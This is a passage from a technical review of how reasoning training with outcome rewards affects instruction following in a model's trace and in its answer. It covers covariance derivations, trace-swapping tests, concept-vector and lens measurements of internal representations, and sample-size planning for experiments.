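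The team measured how these forced openings affected mathematics performance, not instruction following. A changed opening does not necessarily mean less control, since the mathematics-trained models followed instructions more often on average in the same study's tests on IFEval and IFBench. These models also wrote one continuous response, so the first token began either the working or a direct reply. In a reasoning model, the answer starts at the first token after the marker that closes the trace, so that is the position to examine.

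In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), who share a co-author, Shaohang Wei, with the previous paper, applied a similar measure to larger models. The team compared a 32B Qwen base model with two versions trained by RLVR, using the trained versions' own responses to AIME problems. Predictions hardly differed from the base model's at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. The differences were largest near the start, shrank, and then grew slightly near the end, which the team connects with how the model formats its answer and stops. Such changes could directly affect whether the answer follows instructions. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at more positions, and by larger amounts. This fits the MathIF results, where imitation produced the only large loss, although nobody has linked the two measurements in one model.

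The same team then swapped individual tokens. They had the base model write each response but let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. For the less heavily changed version, fewer than 40 substitutions per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. Putting fewer than 30 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy back to about 8%. Repeating the experiment but scoring compliance instead of accuracy would show whether a few token choices also account for a loss of control, and whether those tokens are in the trace or the answer.

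### How a reward for correct results can change obedience

A reward for correct results also reinforces whatever accompanies them, as the GRPO example showed with commas. The same goes for obedience. Take one prompt with an instruction. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ its reward, and $c(y)$ equal 1 if it obeys and 0 if not. In an idealized update, the probability of each response grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average:

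$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{ds} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

where $s$ is the amount of training. Multiplying by $c(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the rate at which expected compliance changes:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{ds} = \mathbb{E}[rc] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[c] = \text{Cov}(r, c)$$

Compliance rises if compliant responses receive more reward on average than the others, and falls if they receive less. When reward and compliance are both yes-or-no, their covariance is $p(1-p)(a-b)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that comply, $a$ is the accuracy of compliant responses, and $b$ is the accuracy of the rest.

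Suppose the train question comes with an instruction to use no commas in the answer, and the model is equally likely to give any of four responses. The program rewards a result of 72, so the average reward is 0.75. The last column shows a small step, with $s = 0.1$.

| Sample | Answer obeys? | Result | Reward minus average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 72 | +0.25 | 25% → 25.6% |
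| 2 | yes | 77 | −0.75 | 25% → 23.1% |
| 3 | no | 72 | +0.25 | 25% → 25.6% |
| 4 | no | 72 | +0.25 | 25% → 25.6% |

Half of the responses that comply are correct, compared with all of those that don't. The covariance between compliance and correctness is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.125, and compliance falls from 50% to 48.75%. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

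If the reward required both a correct result and an obedient answer, only sample 1 would earn it, and the covariance would be +0.125. The covariance can never be negative with such a reward, which helps explain why the long Olmo 3.1 run could improve both problem solving and obedience.

The formula also suggests that training could affect control over the trace and control over the answer differently. A model does most of its reasoning in the trace, so restricting how it writes there may well make it less accurate. It has usually found the result by the time it writes the answer, so leaving out commas there should have little effect on accuracy. Training that rewards correct results would then tend to reduce control over the trace and leave control over the answer about the same. No experiment has tested this prediction with matching instructions for the trace and the answer.

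In Fu and colleagues' tests, adding instructions to mathematics problems lowered the share of correct answers in 21 of 23 models. The share fell from 71.43% to 64.29% for Qwen3-14B and from 52.86% to 31.67% for the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But an instruction can distract a model that fails to follow it, so these results don't show that responses that follow an instruction are less accurate than those that don't, given the same prompt.

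The joint scores from Wei and colleagues come closer. Correctness and obedience were nearly unrelated in their base model's responses, with covariances of about +0.004 on MathIF and −0.003 on ReasonIF, which fits the finding that mathematics training left obedience almost unchanged. But these figures pool all the prompts. If the model also obeys more often on easier problems, pooling raises the covariance, and the covariance within a typical prompt could be negative.

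A more serious limit is that the mathematics problems in both teams' training carried no instructions. On such prompts the formula describes only a change in default style, not in control, as with the persona formula earlier. If the probabilities for each prompt could change independently, training on plain problems would leave every prompt with an instruction untouched. Real models share weights across prompts. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$, the effect on compliance with a different prompt $x'$ is approximately

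$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}[c] \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}[c] \cdot \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[r]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The two gradients are the directions in which the weights would have to move to increase compliance on $x'$ and reward on $x$. Compliance rises if these directions broadly agree and falls if they conflict. The formula doesn't say which will happen, so any effect of plain mathematics training on control is a matter of generalization that testers have to measure. The first-token changes on IFEval prompts show that such generalization does occur.

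The same derivation holds for any property of a response, so replacing $c$ with the number of tokens in the trace gives the rate at which traces get longer. A single reward can therefore both lengthen the trace and change the style of the answer, so before-and-after scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

### Whether the trace affects the answer at all

Length can matter only if the model uses the trace, or at least is disturbed by it, when it answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests how much the result depends on the trace. The researchers cut a trace off after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the result it gave after the full trace of $T$ tokens. Their score for causal importance is

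$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where each probability stands for a yes-or-no distribution. A score near 0 means that cutting the trace makes almost no difference.

RLVR training of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks lowered the score on 19 tasks and left it below 0.1 on 18. But a trace that settles the result in its first few tokens would also score close to 0, even if those tokens mattered a lot. A second experiment gives more reason to think the trace mattered little on the low-scoring tasks. Where the trace had little effect and another model could learn little from it, versions trained to answer directly did as well as those trained with a trace, or slightly better. On the other tasks, the versions trained with a trace did better by 18 percentage points.

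The model in these experiments had no earlier training on long traces. On eight tasks where the score had been close to 0, the final score rose from roughly 0.05 to 0.4 when the model was trained to imitate 64 traces from a stronger model before RLVR. So the concern applies more to models trained by reward alone on simple tasks than to reasoning models in general.

The score measures the result, but the form of the answer can behave differently. A model might be able to give the train's speed as 72 km/h from the start, yet still use commas it was told to avoid after 3,000 tokens of needless working. To measure this with the same cutting procedure, a tester could stop each trace after, say, none, a quarter, half and all of its length, have the model answer, and score compliance each time. If compliance falls steadily as more of the trace is kept, the trace is causing the failures. If compliance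 is low at every point, the cause is how the model answers. As with suppressed traces, the tester should also report answer length.

### Exchanging traces between checkpoints

A more direct test swaps traces between a model's checkpoints from before and after reasoning training, provided both can write traces. Each checkpoint writes a trace for every prompt. The tester then pastes each trace after its prompt, closes it with the marker, and has both checkpoints write an answer. This gives four compliance scores, one for each combination of trace source and answering checkpoint. The last three columns below show invented results for a model whose answer control fell from 80% to 60%.

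| Checkpoint that answers | Trace written by | Trace to blame | Way of answering to blame | Unfamiliar traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | before | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Before | after | 62% | 78% | 55% |
| After | before | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| After | after | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the trace is to blame, the old checkpoint will fail when it reads the new trace, and the new checkpoint will recover when it reads the old one. If training changed the way of answering, each checkpoint will score about the same whichever trace it reads. Results in between can be divided up. Writing $c(W, T)$ for the compliance of checkpoint $W$ after a trace from checkpoint $T$, with $B$ for before and $A$ for after, the part of the loss due to the trace is

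$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(B,B) - c(B,A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c(A,B) - c(A,A)\big]$$

The trace accounts for 18 of the 20 points in the first pattern and 2 in the second. The weights that produce the answer account for the rest.

The third pattern shows how exchanging traces can mislead. Each checkpoint does worse with the other's trace, perhaps because that trace is unlike anything it would produce. The formula would attribute 10 points to the trace and 10 to the weights, a split that looks reasonable but is meaningless. A tester should therefore always report all four scores.

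Some controls help detect whether pasting one checkpoint's trace into another lowers compliance by itself. One is to paste in a different trace that the same checkpoint wrote for the same prompt, which should leave compliance unchanged unless the pasting causes errors. Another is to paste in a trace from an unrelated reasoning model. If both checkpoints then comply less, unfamiliar text is itself harmful. The average probability that a checkpoint assigns to the tokens of the other's trace measures how unfamiliar that trace is. Checkpoints close together in a training run usually write more similar traces than the first and last do, so swapping traces between successive checkpoints may be safer than swapping them directly between the first and last.

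Puerto and colleagues made an exchange of this kind by switching adapters. Their results suggest that the change in answers came from the answering weights in Qwen3 8B and partly from the trace in Phi 4 14B. But those models had been trained to follow instructions while reasoning, so the results don't show which explanation holds for training on mathematics.

Even a clear finding that the new checkpoint's traces do the harm would not show that their length is the reason, because the two checkpoints' traces also differ in content. For example, a trace may include the reminder "the answer must have no commas", which supplies the rule to whichever checkpoint is given that trace. To separate length from content, a tester can draw several traces per prompt from each checkpoint and pair those of nearly equal length. Pairing within a prompt keeps difficulty the same. If the new traces still do more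 harm at equal length, their content is responsible. The pairs will be somewhat unrepresentative because they match the old checkpoint's longest traces with the new one's shortest, so the tester should report how many prompts had no match.

An easier check is to repeat the instruction after the trace for both checkpoints. Suppose this raises the old checkpoint from 80% to 83% and the new one from 60% to 81%. The gap has almost closed, which suggests that the new model was losing track of the instruction during its trace. If the scores rise to 90% and 70% instead, the reminder helps both equally and the 20-point gap remains. Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction only for finished reasoning models, so the gain they report for Qwen3-32B doesn't show whether reasoning training had made the model worse at following instructions.

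For the 7B model with the large loss of compliance after SFT, a full exchange of traces would be hard to interpret because the base model had no practice at reading a separate trace. Cutting the SFT copy's traces short and repeating the instruction would be more practical tests for that model. The 1.5B model's versions from before and after its 8k run are a better pair for an exchange because both write traces. But compliance fell by only 12 prompts out of 420 between them, too few to divide between two causes, so the test would need many more prompts.

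## Measuring what the model represents while it writes something else

Exchanging traces can show which text causes a loss of control, but not what happened to the instruction inside the model. Suppose a user tells a reasoning model to reason only in Spanish, and it writes its whole trace in English. Its activations may never have represented the instruction, may have stopped representing it after a few sentences, or may have represented it throughout while a stronger tendency to reason in English determined the words. The text and the score would be the same in all three cases. A clearer or repeated instruction might help in the first two but would probably do little in the third.

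A model can also represent an instruction it cannot carry out. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning traces. Such a model might represent a word limit and still exceed it.

Asking the model what happened only produces more text, which can be just as misleading. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as "dog", to Gemma-3-27B, a model that reads both images and text, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With one wording of the question, it never said yes. When the team also added a second pattern that made "yes" more likely, the model correctly reported the concept in 38.7% of trials, so the concept must have been available to it. With another wording, adding the second pattern raised "yes" answers to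 39% but correct reports to only 2.7%, and the model often claimed to see the concept in the image instead. Someone reading only the original replies could not have told these two failures apart.

### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) measured representation control in nine released versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Each prompt tells the model to copy a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and write nothing else. It also tells the model either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. The output is the same sentence either way, so a difference in the activations can't come from different output words.

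To find aquariums in the activations, the experimenter first needs to know what they look like there. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. After doing the same for 100 other words, Lindsey subtracted their average. For word $w$ and layer $\ell$, this gives

$$v_w^{(\ell)} = a_w^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} a_b^{(\ell)}$$

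where $a$ is the list of activations recorded for a word. The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common, such as the request for a description. What remains is the concept vector, a list of numbers specific to aquariums.

The next step is to compare this vector with the activations $h_t$ at each of the $T$ tokens of the copied sentence:

$$s_w^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{h_t^{(\ell)} \cdot v_w^{(\ell)}}{\|h_t^{(\ell)}\|\,\|v_w^{(\ell)}\|}$$

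The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Representation control in a layer is the score with the "think" instruction minus the score with the "don't think" instruction.

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Let the concept vector be (0, 1). If the activations are (4, 3) under "think", their length is 5 and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If they are (4.9, 1) under "don't think", their length is again about 5 and the similarity is about 0.2. Representation control is the difference between the two similarities, about 0.4.

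Activations in a layer may have a positive similarity to some concept vectors whatever the text is about, so a score above zero doesn't by itself show that the model represents the word. Lindsey therefore also computed the similarity to the concept vectors of many unrelated words, such as "islands" and "zebras". These scores give a baseline for words the model has no reason to represent, and the score for "aquariums" has to be clearly higher to count as evidence.

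All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The representation was above this baseline in every model under the first instruction, and in most models under the second. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank toward the end. Earlier and less capable models typically had a larger gap. In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, whereas in all the Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline.

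To check whether positive or negative wording alone could explain the gap, Lindsey tested Opus 4.1 with sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums". These produced much smaller gaps or none. But telling the model that it would be rewarded or punished for thinking about the word produced results very similar to the direct instructions. The instruction or incentive therefore mattered more than the positive or negative wording.

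### Silent thought or a drowned-out signal

The final layer matters because the model computes its next-token probabilities from it. If the word is still represented there, Lindsey interprets this as an impulse to say the word, even though the model doesn't say it. If the word has faded by then, he interprets it as a silent thought with effectively no influence on the output. On this reading, newer models are better at keeping what they represent separate from what they write.

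Lindsey also suggests a simpler explanation. More capable models may be more confident about the next token, so its representation drowns out everything else in the last layers. Cosine similarity can't distinguish suppression from drowning out, because it measures how large the concept is relative to the rest of the activations. If information about the next token raised the first number in the example from 4 to 40, the part that represents aquariums would still be 3, but the similarity would fall from 0.6 to 0.07. A tester should therefore also report the size of that part, which would shrink under suppression but not under drowning out.

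There is also evidence that the fade doesn't require a recent or especially capable model. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 example sentences about moral or immoral behavior. Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1, which the team computed from the model's own activations along a chosen direction. The prompt then told the model to imitate one of the labels. The team measured the effect as

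$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations along that direction when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and $\sigma$ is the average of the two standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the effect built up through the layers and then dropped sharply at the last one. This experiment used a direction related to morality instead of a single word, so it isn't a replication, but it is a reason to doubt that the fade is a new skill.

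In the same study, the effect was much larger when the models wrote their own sentences than when the team supplied the text. The copied sentence is important because a model that chooses its own words can change its activations indirectly, by writing words that produce the desired activations when it reads them back. Lindsey points out that even with fixed text, the effect may be a by-product of preparing to write something related to the examples. Lindsey's own experiment has a similar weakness, though its prompt tells the model to write only the sentence.

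### Why the trend says little about reasoning training

Reasoning training may not explain the difference between older and newer Claude models. Newer models have generally had more of it, but they also differ in many other ways, which Lindsey lists among the study's limitations. The study also includes unreleased variants that share a pretrained model with the released versions but had different later training, intended to avoid refusals. Comparing a variant with its released version comes closer to isolating the effect of one stage of training, but that stage did not target reasoning.

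Other studies also cast doubt on the trend itself. Ji-An and colleagues found that control over activations generally increased with model size, whereas Lindsey found a larger gap in less capable models. Some of this disagreement could come from the units. The cosine between two random lists of $n$ numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.016 for 4,096 numbers and 0.008 for 16,384. A difference of 0.02 therefore means less in a narrow model than in a wide one. Dividing the gap by the spread of the scores for unrelated words would make models easier to compare:

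$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{s_{\text{think}}^{(\ell)} - s_{\text{don't}}^{(\ell)}}{\sigma_{\text{unrelated}}^{(\ell)}}$$

The basic effect also appears outside Claude. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had a vision-language model write a fixed sentence about a picture, such as "This is a photo of a dog", while the prompt told it either to imagine something else or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, the model's activations were more similar to the named concept under "imagine" for 95–99% of the 150 concepts tested. For an unrelated concept, the share was 35–59%, which is close to chance. These percentages show how consistent the gap was but not how large, so they can't show whether it shrank in the final layers. The experiment also didn't compare models with and without reasoning training.

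### Reading out the words a model is disposed to say

A concept vector can only find a word that the tester has chosen in advance. A paper published by Anthropic in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a method that produces a ranked list of words instead. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, which they use to translate the activations into words:

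$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" topped the list across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. In the last few layers, the list switched to the next piece of the sentence. This fits Lindsey's drowning-out explanation, though active suppression could produce the same list.

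The paper also includes a condition with no instruction, in which the target word almost never appeared. The word appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and in some trials, though fewer, when the model was told to ignore it. Lindsey's wording, "Don't think about X", suppressed the word less than "ignore X" did, and just mentioning the word could bring it up almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. A high score under "think" is therefore weak evidence of control, and testers should rely on the difference in scores between opposite instructions and try several wordings of each.

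The researchers also built concept vectors by a method like Lindsey's and split each into a part made up of the directions their lens reads and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Reasoning training could therefore weaken the part that drives speech while barely changing the overall similarity score, which measuring both parts separately would reveal.

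The lens can also miss information. When the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense, it chose words that fit the tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout. It did appear when the question was about the timing of the events. So a model can use information without being ready to name it, and a word's absence from the readout doesn't prove that the model has lost the instruction.

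The paper also compares a model before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Post-training changed what the lens found. For example, the lens found "damn" when the trained model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a before-and-after test of reasoning training, but it can't separate that training's effect from the effect of the rest of post-training. Neither Lindsey, Ji-An and colleagues nor Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after reasoning training.

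### Internal signs that a model will obey

All these experiments look for the content of an instruction. Another approach looks for signs that the model will comply. *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) identified the internal sign mentioned earlier, which is a direction in the model's representation of the prompt. Moving the representation along that direction raised compliance more than random changes did, without making the responses worse.

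The direction was related more closely to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. After reasoning training, a model might therefore follow one wording of an instruction but not another, even if it can follow both. Researchers who test only one wording could mistake this change for a general loss of control.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) also links internal patterns to obedience. It examines how activations change direction from layer to layer when a model follows instructions, such as an instruction to lie. The pattern was weaker in models that did not follow the instruction reliably. For example, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct obeyed the instruction to lie less often and had a noisier pattern. This may be because averaging mixes responses that obey with responses that don't. If the pattern is strong in every obedient response and absent from the others, a model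 that obeys half the time will show an average pattern of half the strength. A pattern that is weak in every response could produce the same average, so the tester has to compare activations and behavior response by response.

Ability is another possible confounder. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) warns that a model that can't do a task may represent the instruction differently from a capable model, or not at all. The paper therefore scores whether a reply is the kind requested separately from whether it is correct. If a checkpoint from early in training can't copy a sentence or understand the question, a change in its activations would reveal little about control.

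### Running the test before and after reasoning training

To connect activations with whether the model obeys, the tester needs an instruction with a visible result. Capital letters are a good choice because the six models tested in ReasonIF never wrote their traces in capitals when told to. Lindsey also built a concept vector for this kind of property by subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capitals.

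A suitable test could use a pair of open checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3, and proceed as follows:

1. For each checkpoint, build a capital-letters vector and choose the layer that best separates instructions to use capitals from passing mentions of them, using prompts that won't appear in the test.
2. On the test prompts, tell the model to write its trace in capitals and record the similarity at the marker that opens the trace. The model hasn't written anything yet, so its own words can't affect the result.
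3. Count the instruction as represented if the similarity is higher than for 95% of prompts that only mention capital letters. About 5% of prompts will then pass by chance.
4. Let the model write, and check whether the trace is in capitals.
5. Repeat these steps for the answer, using an instruction that names the answer and measuring at the marker that closes the trace. Give both checkpoints the same trace so that differences between traces don't affect the comparison.

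Each response then falls into one of four groups:

| | Instruction obeyed | Instruction not obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Represented** | The model registered the instruction and followed it | The model registered the instruction, but a habit won, it lost track later, or it was unable to comply |
| **Not represented** | The model complied by habit, or the measurement missed the representation | The model did not register the instruction, or the measurement missed the representation |

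Suppose that after reasoning training, obedience falls from 65% to 45% of responses, and the share in which the model represents the instruction but doesn't obey it rises from 15% to 35%. If the two groups in the bottom row stay the same size, the model represents the instruction as often as before but obeys it less often. If the share in which the model neither represents nor obeys the instruction grows by 20 points instead, the model represents the instruction less often. A score based on text alone would be 45% in both cases.

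Measuring again further into the trace would show whether a model loses track of an instruction it registered at the start. The tester can paste the same ordinary text after the opening marker, once with the instruction in the prompt and once with only a mention of capitals, so that differences in wording after the marker don't affect the result. If the difference in similarity is clear at the marker but gone 1,000 tokens later, the model has probably lost track of the instruction. But the pasted text isn't in capitals, and the model might drop an instruction that the text has already broken. Repeating the test with a shorter version of the text would help separate this effect from the effect of length.

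Even a strong representation may have no influence on what the model writes. A tester can check by adding more of the capital-letters vector to the activations and seeing whether the model follows the instruction more often. Adding enough of it may produce capitals without any instruction, so the tester should also run the test without the instruction, and again with a random vector of the same length. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used both kinds of control. Gemma named the added concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, and in 3.3% when the prompt didn't mention them.

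Lindsey's copying test is also worth running on both checkpoints, but reasoning models need an extra precaution. A model told to think about aquariums may write about them in its trace, and any sign of aquariums in the activations during the answer could come from that text. An empty trace prevents this, though empty traces may be rare in the model's training. To test the trace as well, the tester can place the sentence to be copied between the thinking markers.

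### When a concept vector no longer fits

The easiest mistake is to build a concept vector on the first checkpoint and use it on both. Training changes the weights, so the same concept may be represented by a different direction afterwards. If the direction for aquariums has moved by 60 degrees and the rest of the activations are unrelated to the old vector, the measured similarity will be halved, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The tester would then mistake the change in direction for a large loss of representation control.

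Even within one checkpoint, a concept's direction can depend on how the tester builds the vector. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made one set of vectors for Gemma from words and another from pictures. The word vector closest to each picture vector represented the same concept in only 4% of cases at layer 13, and in 67% at layer 53. The same test works between checkpoints. If most vectors from the first checkpoint no longer match the second checkpoint's vectors for the same words, the old set is unsafe to use on the second checkpoint.

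Building new vectors for each checkpoint by the same recipe is better, but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Before reasoning training, the last token of "Tell me about aquariums" comes right before an answer, so the activations there may already contain plans for what to say about aquariums. Afterward, the same token may come before a long trace, and the activations may represent less about aquariums. The new vector could then be noisier and give lower similarities, even if the model controls its representations just as well. To check for this, one can measure each vector's similarity to activations from ordinary sentences about its concept. If that similarity falls by as much as the gap between "think" and "don't think" does, the vector is a more likely cause than a loss of control.

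## A worked test with sample sizes and possible results

A direct test would train copies of one model with different rewards and score how well each copy follows the same instructions in its trace and in its answer throughout training. Wei and colleagues came closest, but they trained each branch only once, and their two benchmarks probably scored much the same text. A better test needs enough prompts and enough training runs, and testers are more likely to underestimate how many runs they need.

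### The branches and the prompts

The starting model must already write a trace between markers, or there is no trace control to lose. The openly released 7B Olmo 3 Think checkpoint after SFT is a reasonable choice. The test then measures the effect of reinforcement learning, not of the imitation that came before it. Two branches start from this checkpoint:

- The mathematics branch trains on plain problems and earns a reward for each correct result.
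- The combined branch trains on the same problems, but half of them carry an instruction about the trace or the answer. On those, a response earns the reward only if it gets the right result and obeys the instruction.

The branches differ in both their prompts and their rewards. If their scores differ, a third branch with the combined branch's prompts and the mathematics branch's reward would show whether the prompts or the rewards matter.

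One or two copies trained on random rewards would also be useful. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek, after which the models often ignored an instruction to reason in English. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded following such instructions raised compliance in one model from 44.8% to 53.9%. Compliance stayed about the same with random rewards, so the rise probably came from the reward rather than from further training alone.

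The test needs 2,400 problems with known results, 400 for each of six instruction types that did not appear in training. Each problem appears three times: with an instruction about the trace, with the same instruction about the answer, and with no instruction. A pilot can identify instruction types that the starting model sometimes obeys in both the trace and the answer but rarely satisfies when not instructed to. The checkers need the safeguards described earlier against truncated and nearly empty texts.

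Using 400 problems with all six instructions would also give 2,400 prompts, but a model's results on the same problem tend to be correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this kind of correlation tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Adding more problems also wouldn't make the results apply to instruction types beyond the six tested.

The tester scores the starting model once, then scores each run a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and at the end. The tester chooses the final checkpoint in advance as the main comparison because early scores can be misleading. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), four runs trained with different rewards scored between 7.3% and 73.2% on a programming benchmark after one pass through the data, mostly because some had learned the response format sooner. By the fifth pass, their programming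 scores were similar.

It also helps to compare the starting model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, drew two sets of answers from each of 40 model versions. The 95% interval for the difference between the sets excluded zero for two versions, about the number expected by chance. Wei and colleagues happened to measure one checkpoint twice, and the share of mathematics problems it never solved was 64.1% in one measurement and 65.6% in the other. Kaplan also saw an unchanged model's scores vary by up to about 3 points between servers, so all checkpoints should run on the same server.

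### How many prompts

Take a starting score of 57% for the answer, which is about the average in ReasonIF. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 52%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With separate prompts for each checkpoint, the number needed per checkpoint is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.025}+z_{0.20})^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two scores, and the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. This gives 7.85 × (0.245 + 0.250) / 0.0025, or about 1,550 prompts. With 300 prompts, the size of ReasonIF, the smallest fall the test would reliably detect is about 11 points.

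Showing that the answer fell by more than the trace takes more prompts, because the comparison involves four scores and each has its own error. If the answer falls by 5 points and the trace stays at 15.6%, the number per score is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.245+0.250+0.132+0.132)}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

A significant fall in control over the answer and a non-significant fall in control over the trace do not show that the two falls differ, because the second may have only narrowly missed the significance threshold.

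Reusing the same prompts at both checkpoints lowers these numbers, because a prompt that is hard before training is usually hard afterward. Only prompts that switch between pass and fail then add to the error. If a share *a* pass only before training and a share *b* only after, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[a+b-(a-b)^2\big]}{(a-b)^2}$$

With *a* at 12.5% and *b* at 7.5%, the fall is again 5 points, but 620 prompts are enough. A 20% switching rate is plausible, since Senthil Kumar saw 10–20% of prompts switch when he turned thinking on or off, but training might cause more switching. If results before and after were unrelated, about half the prompts would switch and the reduction in sample size would disappear. For the four-score comparison, a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints in each text would roughly halve the 2,400, provided the changes in the two texts are unrelated.

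The full 2,400 prompts are still useful for testing each instruction type separately. With 400 prompts per type and 20% switching, the smallest detectable change for one type is about 6 points, before any correction for testing several types. Six types in two texts make 12 comparisons, enough that the chance of at least one false alarm matters. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The library can also use simulation to estimate the sample size needed when models tend to fail on the same prompts.

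Sampling several responses per prompt makes smaller differences detectable, but only to a limit. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the choice of questions still adds error. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

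### Equal in points, unequal in odds

If both scores fall by 10 points, the effects of training on the two texts are equal in points but may differ in log-odds. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the usual alternative to points and compare how often the model obeys with how often it doesn't.

| Text | Score | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds | Share of compliance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57% → 47% | 10 | 0.40 | 18% |
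| Trace | 15.6% → 5.6% | 10 | 1.14 | 64% |

On the log-odds scale, the trace fell nearly three times as far as the answer. The two falls would be equal on that scale if the trace went from 15.6% to 11.0%, but the answer would then have fallen more than twice as far in percentage points.

Both scales are valid. The drop in percentage points shows how many more responses in a hundred will break the instruction. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly training affected the reasoning and the response, because a score that starts low can't fall by many points. Researchers should report both and state in advance which one they will use for the main comparison. If the reasoning score fell more on one scale and the response score fell more on the other, the safe conclusion is that both fell.

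Log-odds are unreliable for scores near zero and undefined at exactly zero. The common correction adds half a response to the passes and half to the failures, but it gives unstable results. For the 43 ReasonIF prompts that require capital letters, going from no passes to one raises the corrected log-odds by 1.12, about as much as the trace's whole fall in the table. It's better to report the counts with an upper limit on the true pass rate. If a model's true rate is *p*, its chance of failing all *n* prompts is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Zero passes out of 43 are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

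Intervals across training runs need the same care. For rates near 0 or 1 with only ten runs, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) resamples the runs with replacement many times to see how much the average moves, rather than using the usual formula. But if every run scores zero, every resample does too, so the interval has no width even though the true rate is still uncertain.

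An instruction type that starts at zero can show a gain but not a fall, so it should stay out of any average used to compare losses. For such types, a graded measure such as the share of letters in capitals is more informative.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Two runs with the same data and settings end in different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed affects such things as the order of the examples and the responses the model samples. More prompts give a more exact score for one of those models, but they say nothing about what the next run would produce. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs, *m* the number of runs, *v* the variance of the change across prompts and *n* the number of prompts, the standard error of a branch's average change is roughly

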